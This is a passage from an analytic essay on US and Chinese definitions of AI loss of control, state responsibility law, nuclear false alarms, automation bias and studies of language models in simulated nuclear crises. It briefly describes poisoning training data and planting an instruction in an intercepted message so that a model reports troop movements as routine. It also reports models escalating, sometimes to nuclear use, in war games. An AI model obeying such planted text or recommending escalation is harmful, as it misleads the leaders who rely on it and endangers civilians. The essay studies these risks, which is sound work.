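Under Li's definition, which also draws on the framework here, control can be lost when terrorists learn from an AI model how to make weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which include basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. With retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, the model can add to what it learned in training. If nobody manages this effectively, extremists could gain the ability to design, make and use such weapons, and existing controls on the weapons would fail. The English version of Li's paper has "Without insufficient management", which mistakenly reverses the condition.

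In this case the model does what its user asks, and governments lose control of knowledge they have spent decades restricting. The danger is real, but it fits Li's own definition only if "human-intended objectives" means the objectives of the developer or the state rather than the user's.

The American definition leaves out weapons knowledge. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, also separates weapons knowledge from loss of control in a sample safety framework for developers. One category covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. METR drew mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

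The two dangers call for different remedies. Li recommends guardrails that screen what users type and what the model answers, using fixed rules and models that recognise harmful content. These can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but they would do much less about an AI agent that already has access to a power station's controls. For that, operators need a way to cut the AI agent off.

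American and Chinese experts have discussed terrorist misuse even though they classify it differently. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a CISS report on misuse by non-state groups. It followed separate talks in Munich that February with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva. Li wrote the chapter on what states can do at home.

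### Two tests from the law of state responsibility

Li ends by suggesting that two tests from his own field, "effective control" and "overall control", could apply by analogy to AI. International courts have used them to decide when a state is responsible for fighters who are not formally part of its forces. In Li's proposal, "the AI system" would take the place of the armed group.

The effective control test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained, armed and helped to organise the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held that this support did not by itself make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed those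 crimes.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this too strict for organised armed groups. It was hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because some of the charges depended on that. It applied a test of overall control, under which a state controls an armed group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training or equipping it. Nobody has to prove that the state ordered a particular act.

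In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility, but accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. A lawyer who used overall control to argue that a state is responsible for an AI system would therefore be relying on a test that the court has rejected for that purpose.

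Li writes that effective control requires proof that the state directly ordered the actions in question. This is somewhat stricter than the court's version, under which a state can also be responsible if it directed or controlled the operation without ordering the specific crime.

Suppose a navy builds an autonomous submarine, trains its software and sends it to patrol a strait, where it sinks a neutral ferry without orders. Under the overall control test, the state would be responsible because the navy built and equipped the submarine and planned the patrol. Under the effective control test as Li describes it, the state could escape responsibility because nobody ordered the attack. The navy would then have an incentive to give its submarines vague orders and watch them as little as possible.

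Existing law avoids this result because a state answers for its own armed forces without any test of control, even when they exceed their orders. The sailors who launched the submarine belong to the navy, and the submarine is their weapon. The sinking would plainly be the state's conduct, though lawyers could still argue about whether it broke a rule, since some rules depend on what the sailors knew or intended. Courts developed the control tests for human fighters who might be acting for themselves. Software has no legal personality, so a court would look for the people behind it.

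The details of the tests are also hard to apply to AI. Training is much stronger evidence of influence over a model than over a militia, because a developer's training produces most of a model's behaviour, while militia members already have loyalties and can desert. It is also harder to tell what was ordered. An officer may give an AI agent the single instruction to keep a strait open, and the agent may turn it into thousands of steps. If one of them is to jam a satellite, it is unclear whether the officer ordered the jamming.

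The tests would matter more if a government paid a criminal gang to run AI hacking agents against a rival's power grid. A court would then ask whether the state controlled the gang, as it would if the gang used ordinary software. The court would be applying existing law to people, without needing an analogy.

Li's comparison works better for describing degrees of control. A commander who sets the mission, area and rules for a swarm of drones has something like overall control of it, while effective control would mean deciding on each attack. Li does not choose between defining loss of control as the lack of effective control and defining it as the lack of overall control. The first definition would count every autonomous weapon as out of control by design, while the second would count hardly any until something goes badly wrong.

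A state can also be responsible for a weapon it no longer controls. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, but the state that fired it is clearly responsible for where it lands.

### When the crisis itself is out of control

The American team has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers two different situations. In one, the design or technical failure of an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop or contain quickly, or at all. The design alone can cause this, even when every system works as its engineers specified. For example, two countries' automated cyber defences might each treat the other's countermeasures as a new attack, and between them disable networks that neither government meant to touch.

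The entry does not define "quickly." Ten minutes may be too long in a missile crisis, but a government might have days to contain a fault in its supply software.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, places crises on a spectrum according to how well a state can cope with them, and defines a catastrophic event as one that demands the highest levels of state response. By this measure, the same cyberattack could be a catastrophe for a small state and an expensive but manageable problem for a large one. CNAS also warns that AI can weaken a state's ability to cope by polluting public information. A definition based on a damage threshold would not capture this effect until people were hurt.

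In the other American situation, a government uses an AI-powered asset deliberately, by accident or without authority, while governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether a rival's escalation is intentional. This can happen without anyone losing control of a machine. For example, an AI-guided drone might fly close to a rival's submarine base. Its operators can recall it at any moment, but they don't know whether the rival sees the flight as routine or as preparation for a first strike. The rival cannot tell whether a commander sent the drone there or it strayed because of a navigation error.

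The definition includes uses of AI that happen amid confusion AI did not cause, so if two governments already misunderstand each other, either government's use of an AI asset could meet it. Because the definition also depends on how confident governments feel, it leaves out the case of a president who is certain that an accidental shot was deliberate, even though that president is more likely to retaliate than one who has doubts.

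The Chinese counterpart to this entry is probably in the Part I glossary of March 2025, since the terms that the Americans added that month include both catastrophic risk and this kind of crisis. The CISS web page for Part I describes the exercise, but the definitions are in a separate document. Without that document, it is impossible to tell whether the Chinese team set a numerical threshold for catastrophe or what it would count as a military crisis.

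Chinese experts' fears about a crisis are easier to see in their talks with Europeans. The Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four rounds of these talks in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) groups the risks they identified as technical, human, operational and strategic. Technical risks include biased or opaque algorithms, inputs designed to fool a system, and corrupted training data. Human risks include haste and too much trust in a machine's recommendations. At the operational level, systems may malfunction or misread events in the field, and fake images may inflame tensions. At the strategic level, AI may make states readier to use force and more distrustful of one another.

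None of the scenarios involves a machine that seeks power. In one, decision-support software at sea misidentified civilian vessels, and the agencies and countries involved had no standard way to communicate about the incident. Another involved AI-enabled weapons on land. The experts asked who should be held responsible for unintended harm, and whether the algorithm, the operators or the supervision of their decisions had caused it.

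People can keep the formal authority to stop a machine but lack the time or inclination to use it. The participants recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds can still overrule the software, so the American definition of loss of control hardly covers him. Li's requirement of "effective" oversight comes closer to covering his case.

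The participants also warned that the growing role of private companies may weaken direct state control over critical technologies. The American crisis definition refers only to what government action can halt, but the engineers able to shut down a model may work for the company that runs it.

### Defining risk as a form of competition

Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese terminology, thinks that differences over what counts as a risk are partly a contest for influence. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why rival countries go back to competing after their experts agree at conferences that AI threatens everyone. Dong's answer is that defining the risk has itself become a way to compete.

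According to one argument, nuclear weapons have measurable effects such as blast and radiation, and climate change has measurable indicators, but nobody can show conclusively whether the greatest risk from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Whoever gets a definition of AI risk accepted as the scientific consensus therefore also influences technical standards, markets and the distribution of power.

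Dong applies this to every side, including China. American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its expertise in regulating data. China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Companies and academic disciplines likewise stress the risks they are best placed to handle.

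The two definitions of loss of control only partly support this. Treating weapons knowledge as a loss of control fits a state that already regulates what chatbots may say, and the American examples of deception and self-improvement resemble the research interests of American AI companies. But Dong treats existential risk as an American theme, while the most dramatic takeover scenario in either team's work on the term comes from a Chinese standards committee.

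Wasil and Durgin also found experts in both countries who worry about systems that escape human control and about intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their survey cannot show how common these worries are. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026) sees the two countries beginning to agree at least on the importance of AI safety, and points to recent statements by the heads of leading AI companies in both.

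Dong's contrast with nuclear weapons is also too simple. Physicists can measure a blast, but McNamara's figure for how much destruction would deter an enemy was a judgement, and it helped him resist the Air Force's request for a new bomber. Interests shaped the definition of nuclear danger as well, but the superpowers still signed arms control treaties.

Dong accepts that the dangers may be real and does not think cooperation is hopeless, but recommends giving up on a single global framework and letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. That could work for chatbots, since each country can have its own rules. It is less promising for a military crisis, in which two governments have to understand the same message in the same way.

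### What the differences would change

Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other whenever a military AI system went out of control. The Chinese definition would require a report on any system that failed to do what people intended, including the targeting program whose mistake an officer caught in time, which the American definition would exclude. If each country followed its own definition, China would receive few notices and might suspect that the United States was hiding incidents, while the United States would receive so many that it might stop reading them.

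The legal test for state responsibility would affect whether a rival believed that an attack was unintended. A navy whose submarine has sunk a ferry by mistake will want to explain quickly that nobody ordered the attack. If the state were responsible only for attacks it had directly ordered, this explanation would also be a legal defence, so the other government would have reason to doubt it. If the state were responsible even without an order, as existing law provides, the navy would gain less by claiming to have lost control, and the claim would be easier to believe.

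## Wrong warnings and bad advice to leaders

A president who fully controls every machine in the armed forces can still order a nuclear strike because of a false warning. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own. The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024 leaves the decision with a human, but does not limit the AI-generated warnings and advice that person receives.

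### From sensor to order

Suppose a satellite photographs forty trucks leaving a rival's missile base at night. An image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories, labels the trucks as mobile missile launchers with a score of 80%. A second program combines this label with intercepted radio messages and reports from informants. A language model summarizes all of this in half a page for the president, and a decision-support system recommends moving the country's own missiles out of their bases. The president agrees and gives the order.

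Errors can enter at every step. The classifier learned from labelled photographs and may fail on a new type of truck or a base under snow. Its 80% score may not mean that it is right four times out of five, because many classifiers give high scores even when they are wrong. The second program may count the same evidence twice, for instance if the informant had only heard a rumour about the radio messages. The language model may leave out the 80% score and write that launchers have left the base. The recommendation depends on the goal engineers gave the system. If the goal is to protect the country's missiles, the software will tend to favour moving them early, even though the rival may see this as preparation for an attack.

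If each of the four programs is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. Officers may catch some of the mistakes, so the chain could be right more often. But a president who reads half a page can't easily tell which step to question.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, calls it a paradox that armed forces adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but introduce new kinds of unpredictability by doing so. A classifier can be very reliable on pictures like those it learned from, so her description of machine learning as "inherently unreliable" goes too far. But a crisis tends to produce unfamiliar pictures, on which the classifier may be less reliable.

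Time pressure makes all of this worse. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning, so a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Garcia fears that leaders will feel compelled to approve a response before they understand the situation. Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive a first strike have the strongest reason to hurry. If AI cut the analysis from five minutes to one, the president would gain four minutes, unless commanders responded by demanding an answer sooner.

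### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can produce alarms that are usually false. Assume that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alarm means a real attack:

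(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

Suppose a warning system runs for 100,000 days, in which we would expect one attack and ten false alarms. About one alarm in eleven would then be real. An officer who knows that the system detects 99% of attacks may wrongly conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

In a crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to 1 in 1,000. The same alarm then means a 91% chance of attack. The table shows how this result changes with other assumptions. The second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

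| Situation | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one alarm | 9% |
| Crisis, one alarm | 91% |
| Ordinary day, one alarm, with false alarms a tenth as common | 50% |
| Crisis, one alarm, with false alarms ten times as common | 50% |
| Ordinary day, both sensors raise an alarm | 99.9% |
| Crisis, one sensor raises an alarm and the other doesn't | 9% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If AI raised the detection rate from 99% to 100%, the chance that a warning on an ordinary day was real would still be 9%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that chance to 50%. A crisis may bring exercises, jamming and unusual flights, which could make false alarms more common than the 91% figure assumes.

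A second sensor helps a great deal only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the same AI model processes the data from a satellite and a radar, one flaw in the model could cause false alarms from both. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could also share a flaw.

Even at 91%, about one retaliation in eleven would be an unprovoked nuclear attack.

### Two false alarms

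Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers of a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as the flames of rockets.

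Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, so the crisis row of the table may fit his situation better than the row for an ordinary day. Even so, his point about the number of missiles could have outweighed the alarm. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show that few, the 91% falls back to about 9%.

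Engineers could build this reasoning into software by giving it data on the likely size of an attack. Petrov's distrust of the system would be harder to build in, because a program that classifies flashes of light has no information about how hurriedly the satellites were finished. The case shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because much of the story rests on Petrov's own recollections, he later admitted that he had been unsure, and an alarm would have led to a launch only if his superiors had acted on it.

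On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed an exercise scenario into the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and knew within minutes that no missiles were coming. They could do this because the original data were available separately from the display. If a language model's summary replaced the display, designers would have to keep that separate access to the data.

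### Forged evidence

An adversary can also cause errors deliberately. Soldiers could paint a truck with a pattern that makes a classifier label it as a bus, or build wooden trucks that it misclassifies as launchers. Spies could slip mislabelled pictures into the training data years before a war. If an enemy knows that a language model processes intercepted messages, it could plant one containing an instruction to describe all troop movements as routine. Garcia warns that a system which works well in tests may behave unpredictably when an adversary manipulates its inputs. Such tricks can hide a real attack or simulate one that isn't happening.

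Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. In March 2022 a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. A more worrying case, from December 2016, involved only text. A website invented a story that an Israeli politician had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that his country had nuclear weapons too.

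A government is very unlikely to launch missiles because of a video on the internet, but a convincing forgery could make an attack seem more probable before any alarm sounds. In the example above, raising that probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 91%. A forger could do this without tampering with a satellite, but a false alarm would have to happen while people still believed the video. With one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the forger would need considerable luck unless they could also cause the alarm.

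Forgeries can also harm honest communication. A president who goes on television to explain that a missile test went astray needs the rival to believe that the broadcast is real.

### Too much trust and too little

Officers may miss many of these errors because people often defer to machines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when evidence contradicts it, and calls this a greater danger than the technology itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes. Their case studies cover Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and air defence in the US Army and Navy.

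In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The human crew made the final decision to fire, but they had only moments to decide and little information besides the machine's classification. They fired and killed both airmen.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most prone to automation bias. In a preregistered experiment, they gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their competence. Trust also varied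 with task difficulty and with how competent the human or AI helper was said to be.

If officers behave like these adults, a short introduction to AI might do more harm than no training at all. But most of the participants were not officers, and no lives depended on their answers. Earlier research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so a president might ignore a machine's good advice as well as follow its bad advice. Better training may help. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that a study of West Point cadets suggested training could reduce the bias, though he thought the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

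### The war games of 2024

A model's advice matters more if people tend to follow it. In 2024, two groups tested what language models would advise, using models that are now several generations old. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, worked on both studies.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, with copies of the same model governing all eight in each simulation. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and on every turn each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

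All five models escalated at the start, even without an initial incident, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over a simulation. The nations built up their armed forces, and the level of escalation sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario with no initial incident, they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. But a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions. That version differed from the models companies sold to the public, but people can undo much of this training in some models.

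The neutral scenario was not entirely neutral, because the nations' goals sometimes conflicted from the start. The experiment also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) organised 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group. Teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round they learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and had to plan what to do next. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulate teams of six experts in the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the setup.

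The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could easily have missed smaller differences, so GPT-3.5's result offers limited reassurance. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

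In the first round, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the new weapon select targets. The simulated debates contained implausibly little disagreement. Whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a general who used such a model to rehearse an argument among advisers would learn little about how real people disagree.

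### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated nuclear crises. In each game, models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

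On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in a 5 to 15% chance that a nuclear-level action would accidentally turn into something more severe. Only the side that took the action knew when this had been an accident.

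At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes three all-out wars, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen severe but lesser actions, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

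GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. Without one, its highest level of escalation was typically nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and it won six of eight. Tests using only open-ended crises would have made it look cautious. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

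No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

The game's rules partly explain this result. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that played well would therefore escalate. Real leaders would also have to consider the people who would die. No human teams played the same game for comparison. For these reasons, the 95% figure is poor evidence of how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons to a president. The effect of deadlines is more relevant because real crises also have them.

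### Asking the same question five times

A larger test, with a different design from Payne's games, came in August 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country that the model advised and added sentences to the briefing to make 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

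Half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. It could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

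These figures are much lower than Payne's, but they measure how often a decision led to nuclear use, while his measure how many games included it. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. The team had set the models to vary their answers somewhat. A defence ministry could turn this setting down to get the same recommendation more often, but that would make a doubtful answer seem more certain than it is.

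Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate. Three of the models also recommended nuclear options more often when the briefing emphasized the danger to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. This effect is harder to excuse, since an aide who wanted a strike could get more support for it by rewriting the briefing.

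### What a game can show about an adviser

Games of this kind are good at revealing a model's weaknesses, but even a hundred of them could not prove that it is always cautious. If a developer claims that it is, one game in which the model acts recklessly is enough to refute the claim. The games can also show whether a model's answer depends on something that should be irrelevant.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same account of nine rounds of a war game and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Launching was always the winning move in the game, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons, so recommending a launch is not in itself a sign of recklessness. The effect of language is still a problem, because an adviser's view of a war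 shouldn't depend on the language of the briefing.

In the same experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered once the question became a move in a board game. Rivera and colleagues tried to keep their models from treating the crisis as a game by telling them that actions would have real-world consequences. Nobody can be sure that a model treats a fictional crisis like a real one. War games are also imperfect guides to how people would act, because the players know they are playing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments to generate and test ideas, but warns that they cannot replace history, formal theory or experiments with people.

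None of these experiments put a model beside a human leader and measured whether its advice changed the leader's decision, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, and nobody had to act on the recommendations that Jensen and colleagues collected. The risk from an AI adviser also depends on how often officials consult it, who writes the briefing and whether the president trusts it. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who carry out a model's proposals with little thought would effectively put the model in charge, but we cannot infer how likely that is from how often models recommend nuclear use in a game.

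### The case for using AI

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew would have done better to rely on the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. Some crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

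AI could also improve the warnings themselves, as some evidence from medicine suggests. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 80,000 women, doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found about a fifth more cancers than doctors who did not, with no increase in false alarms. Missile warning is harder because engineers have no recorded nuclear missile attacks to learn from and have to rely on test launches and simulations, while developers of cancer software have many thousands of confirmed cases.

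Software could also slow down a hasty decision. Before recommending a response, it could be required to show the original images, report whether a second sensor detected the same thing and list possible innocent explanations. Payne's games give this idea some support. Claude once wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and chose to de-escalate. In another game it identified a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply. A president might benefit from a model's analysis of how a crisis could escalate out of control, even if nobody should follow the model's choice of action. But no experiment cited here tested whether such an analysis would make a leader more careful.

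Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao wants both governments to consider the potential benefits of AI in nuclear systems. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* warns that without clear guidance, armed forces may miss valuable uses of AI or, worse, adopt it in ways that weaken nuclear safety and deterrence.

Horowitz (2026) thinks automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. This is plausible for targeting software that officers use every day and whose mistakes they soon discover. Officers get much less practice with nuclear warning. With one false alarm every 27 years, an officer could serve a whole career without seeing one.

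## Incentives to strike first

A government can have reasons to attack first even when its sensors, software and advisers all give it accurate information. Suppose a satellite network correctly shows a president where all of a rival's mobile missile launchers are tonight. If war already seems likely, the president may prefer to destroy the launchers now. The rival's leaders, who know what the satellites can do, may therefore decide to fire first.

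### Finding hidden missiles

Missile silos do not move, so an enemy can locate them in peacetime and keep weapons aimed at them for decades. Nuclear powers therefore put some of their missiles on submarines, and some countries also put missiles on trucks that can leave their bases and hide in forests or tunnels.

A truck carrying a missile launcher is easy to photograph but hard to follow. Ordinary cameras can't see through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites can, but their images are difficult to read, and a satellite in low orbit passes over quickly. AI can compare each new image with the last one of the same place, flag objects the size of a launcher and check them against intercepted radio signals. It can then direct the next satellite or a drone to the most promising spot. According to the essay *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), combining sources in this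 way makes it possible to track hidden forces in close to real time.

The attacker still has to hit the truck. By the end of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. On open ground, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight, use weapons based nearby, or fire many more warheads.

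Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. Navies mainly use passive sonar, which picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller through underwater microphones. A quiet submarine may be fainter than the waves, whales and cargo ships around it. Software trained on many recordings might pick out a pattern that a human listener would miss. Even a small gain in range helps, since a microphone with 10% more range covers 21% more sea.

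### The calculation for 100 launchers

The table assumes that a country has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile, and that an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each launcher. The last column also assumes that the loss of one launcher does not change the chance of losing another.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
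|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |

Improving tracking from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths of the weapons that would otherwise survive, the same fraction as improving it from 50% to 90%. A country that felt fairly safe could therefore lose most of its remaining deterrent when an adversary's tracking improves by only a few percentage points.

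To destroy 98% of the launchers, an attacker would need enough warheads as well as good sensors. If one warhead in ten failed, an attacker who used one warhead per launcher could destroy at most 90% of them. Two warheads per launcher would raise that limit to 99%, but the attacker would still have to find 99 of the 100 launchers to destroy 98%.

An average of two survivors can mislead the attacker, because the launchers' chances of survival are not independent. One program may track all of them, so a new kind of camouflage that defeats it could save dozens at once. If the attacker destroys all 100 launchers 95% of the time but only 60 the other 5%, the average is still two survivors, but the attacker will face either none or 40. If each launcher instead had an independent 2% chance of surviving, ten or more would survive in only about one attack in 29,000.

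Shared failure also raises the chance of a perfect strike, from 13% to 95% in this example, which might tempt a reckless leader. But the 95% would be a guess, because an attacker can practise tracking a rival's trucks in peacetime but cannot test how well the tracking will work once the rival expects war and changes its habits.

Even two nuclear weapons that survive a first strike may deter an attacker, because each could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city. They are less likely to deter a leader who already expects a nuclear war.

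Missile defence also makes a small retaliation less frightening. If interceptors stopped each missile with 80% probability, ten surviving missiles would still land two warheads on average, but two surviving missiles would land none 64% of the time. Perry World House notes that in January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American defences, the "Golden Dome for America". A defence that could not stop fifty missiles might stop the two that survived a first strike, so a rival may see it as part of a plan to strike first.

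### What a vulnerable country might do

When a country doubts that its deterrent would survive an attack, most of the steps it can take to protect it make a crisis more dangerous. It can plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm. It can also send its missile trucks into the countryside and its submarines to sea, where they are safer, but this may alarm its rival.

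A government can also delegate launch authority so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand such decisions to machines, partly for lack of training data. That seems right, but a government that fears its rival's AI can delegate them to military officers instead.

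Horowitz suggests that states less confident in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. He is cautious about this because the technology is still young.

Building more missiles is slower but less dangerous in a crisis. If an attacker can destroy 98% of a country's launchers, the country would need 500 for ten to survive on average. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese experts worry about AI's ability to find targets. It says they also see American decisions to add AI to parts of nuclear command as a threat to China's second strike. It describes the result as an arms race that raises the requirements for China's deterrent. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it.

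### Qi Haotian's case for no-first-use

In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian writes that as AI improves reconnaissance and strike weapons, depriving a rival of its second strike becomes "both a possibility and a temptation" for the stronger state. If the weaker state doubts that its forces would survive an attack, it could "in theory" face a choice between using them and losing them. Qi thinks either pressure would weaken deterrence.

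He also considers the competition worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect what it already has and unintentionally frightens the other. He thinks China and the United States both hope that AI will shift the balance in their favour, so each can correctly suspect the other of wanting an advantage, and reassurance alone will not remove the suspicion.

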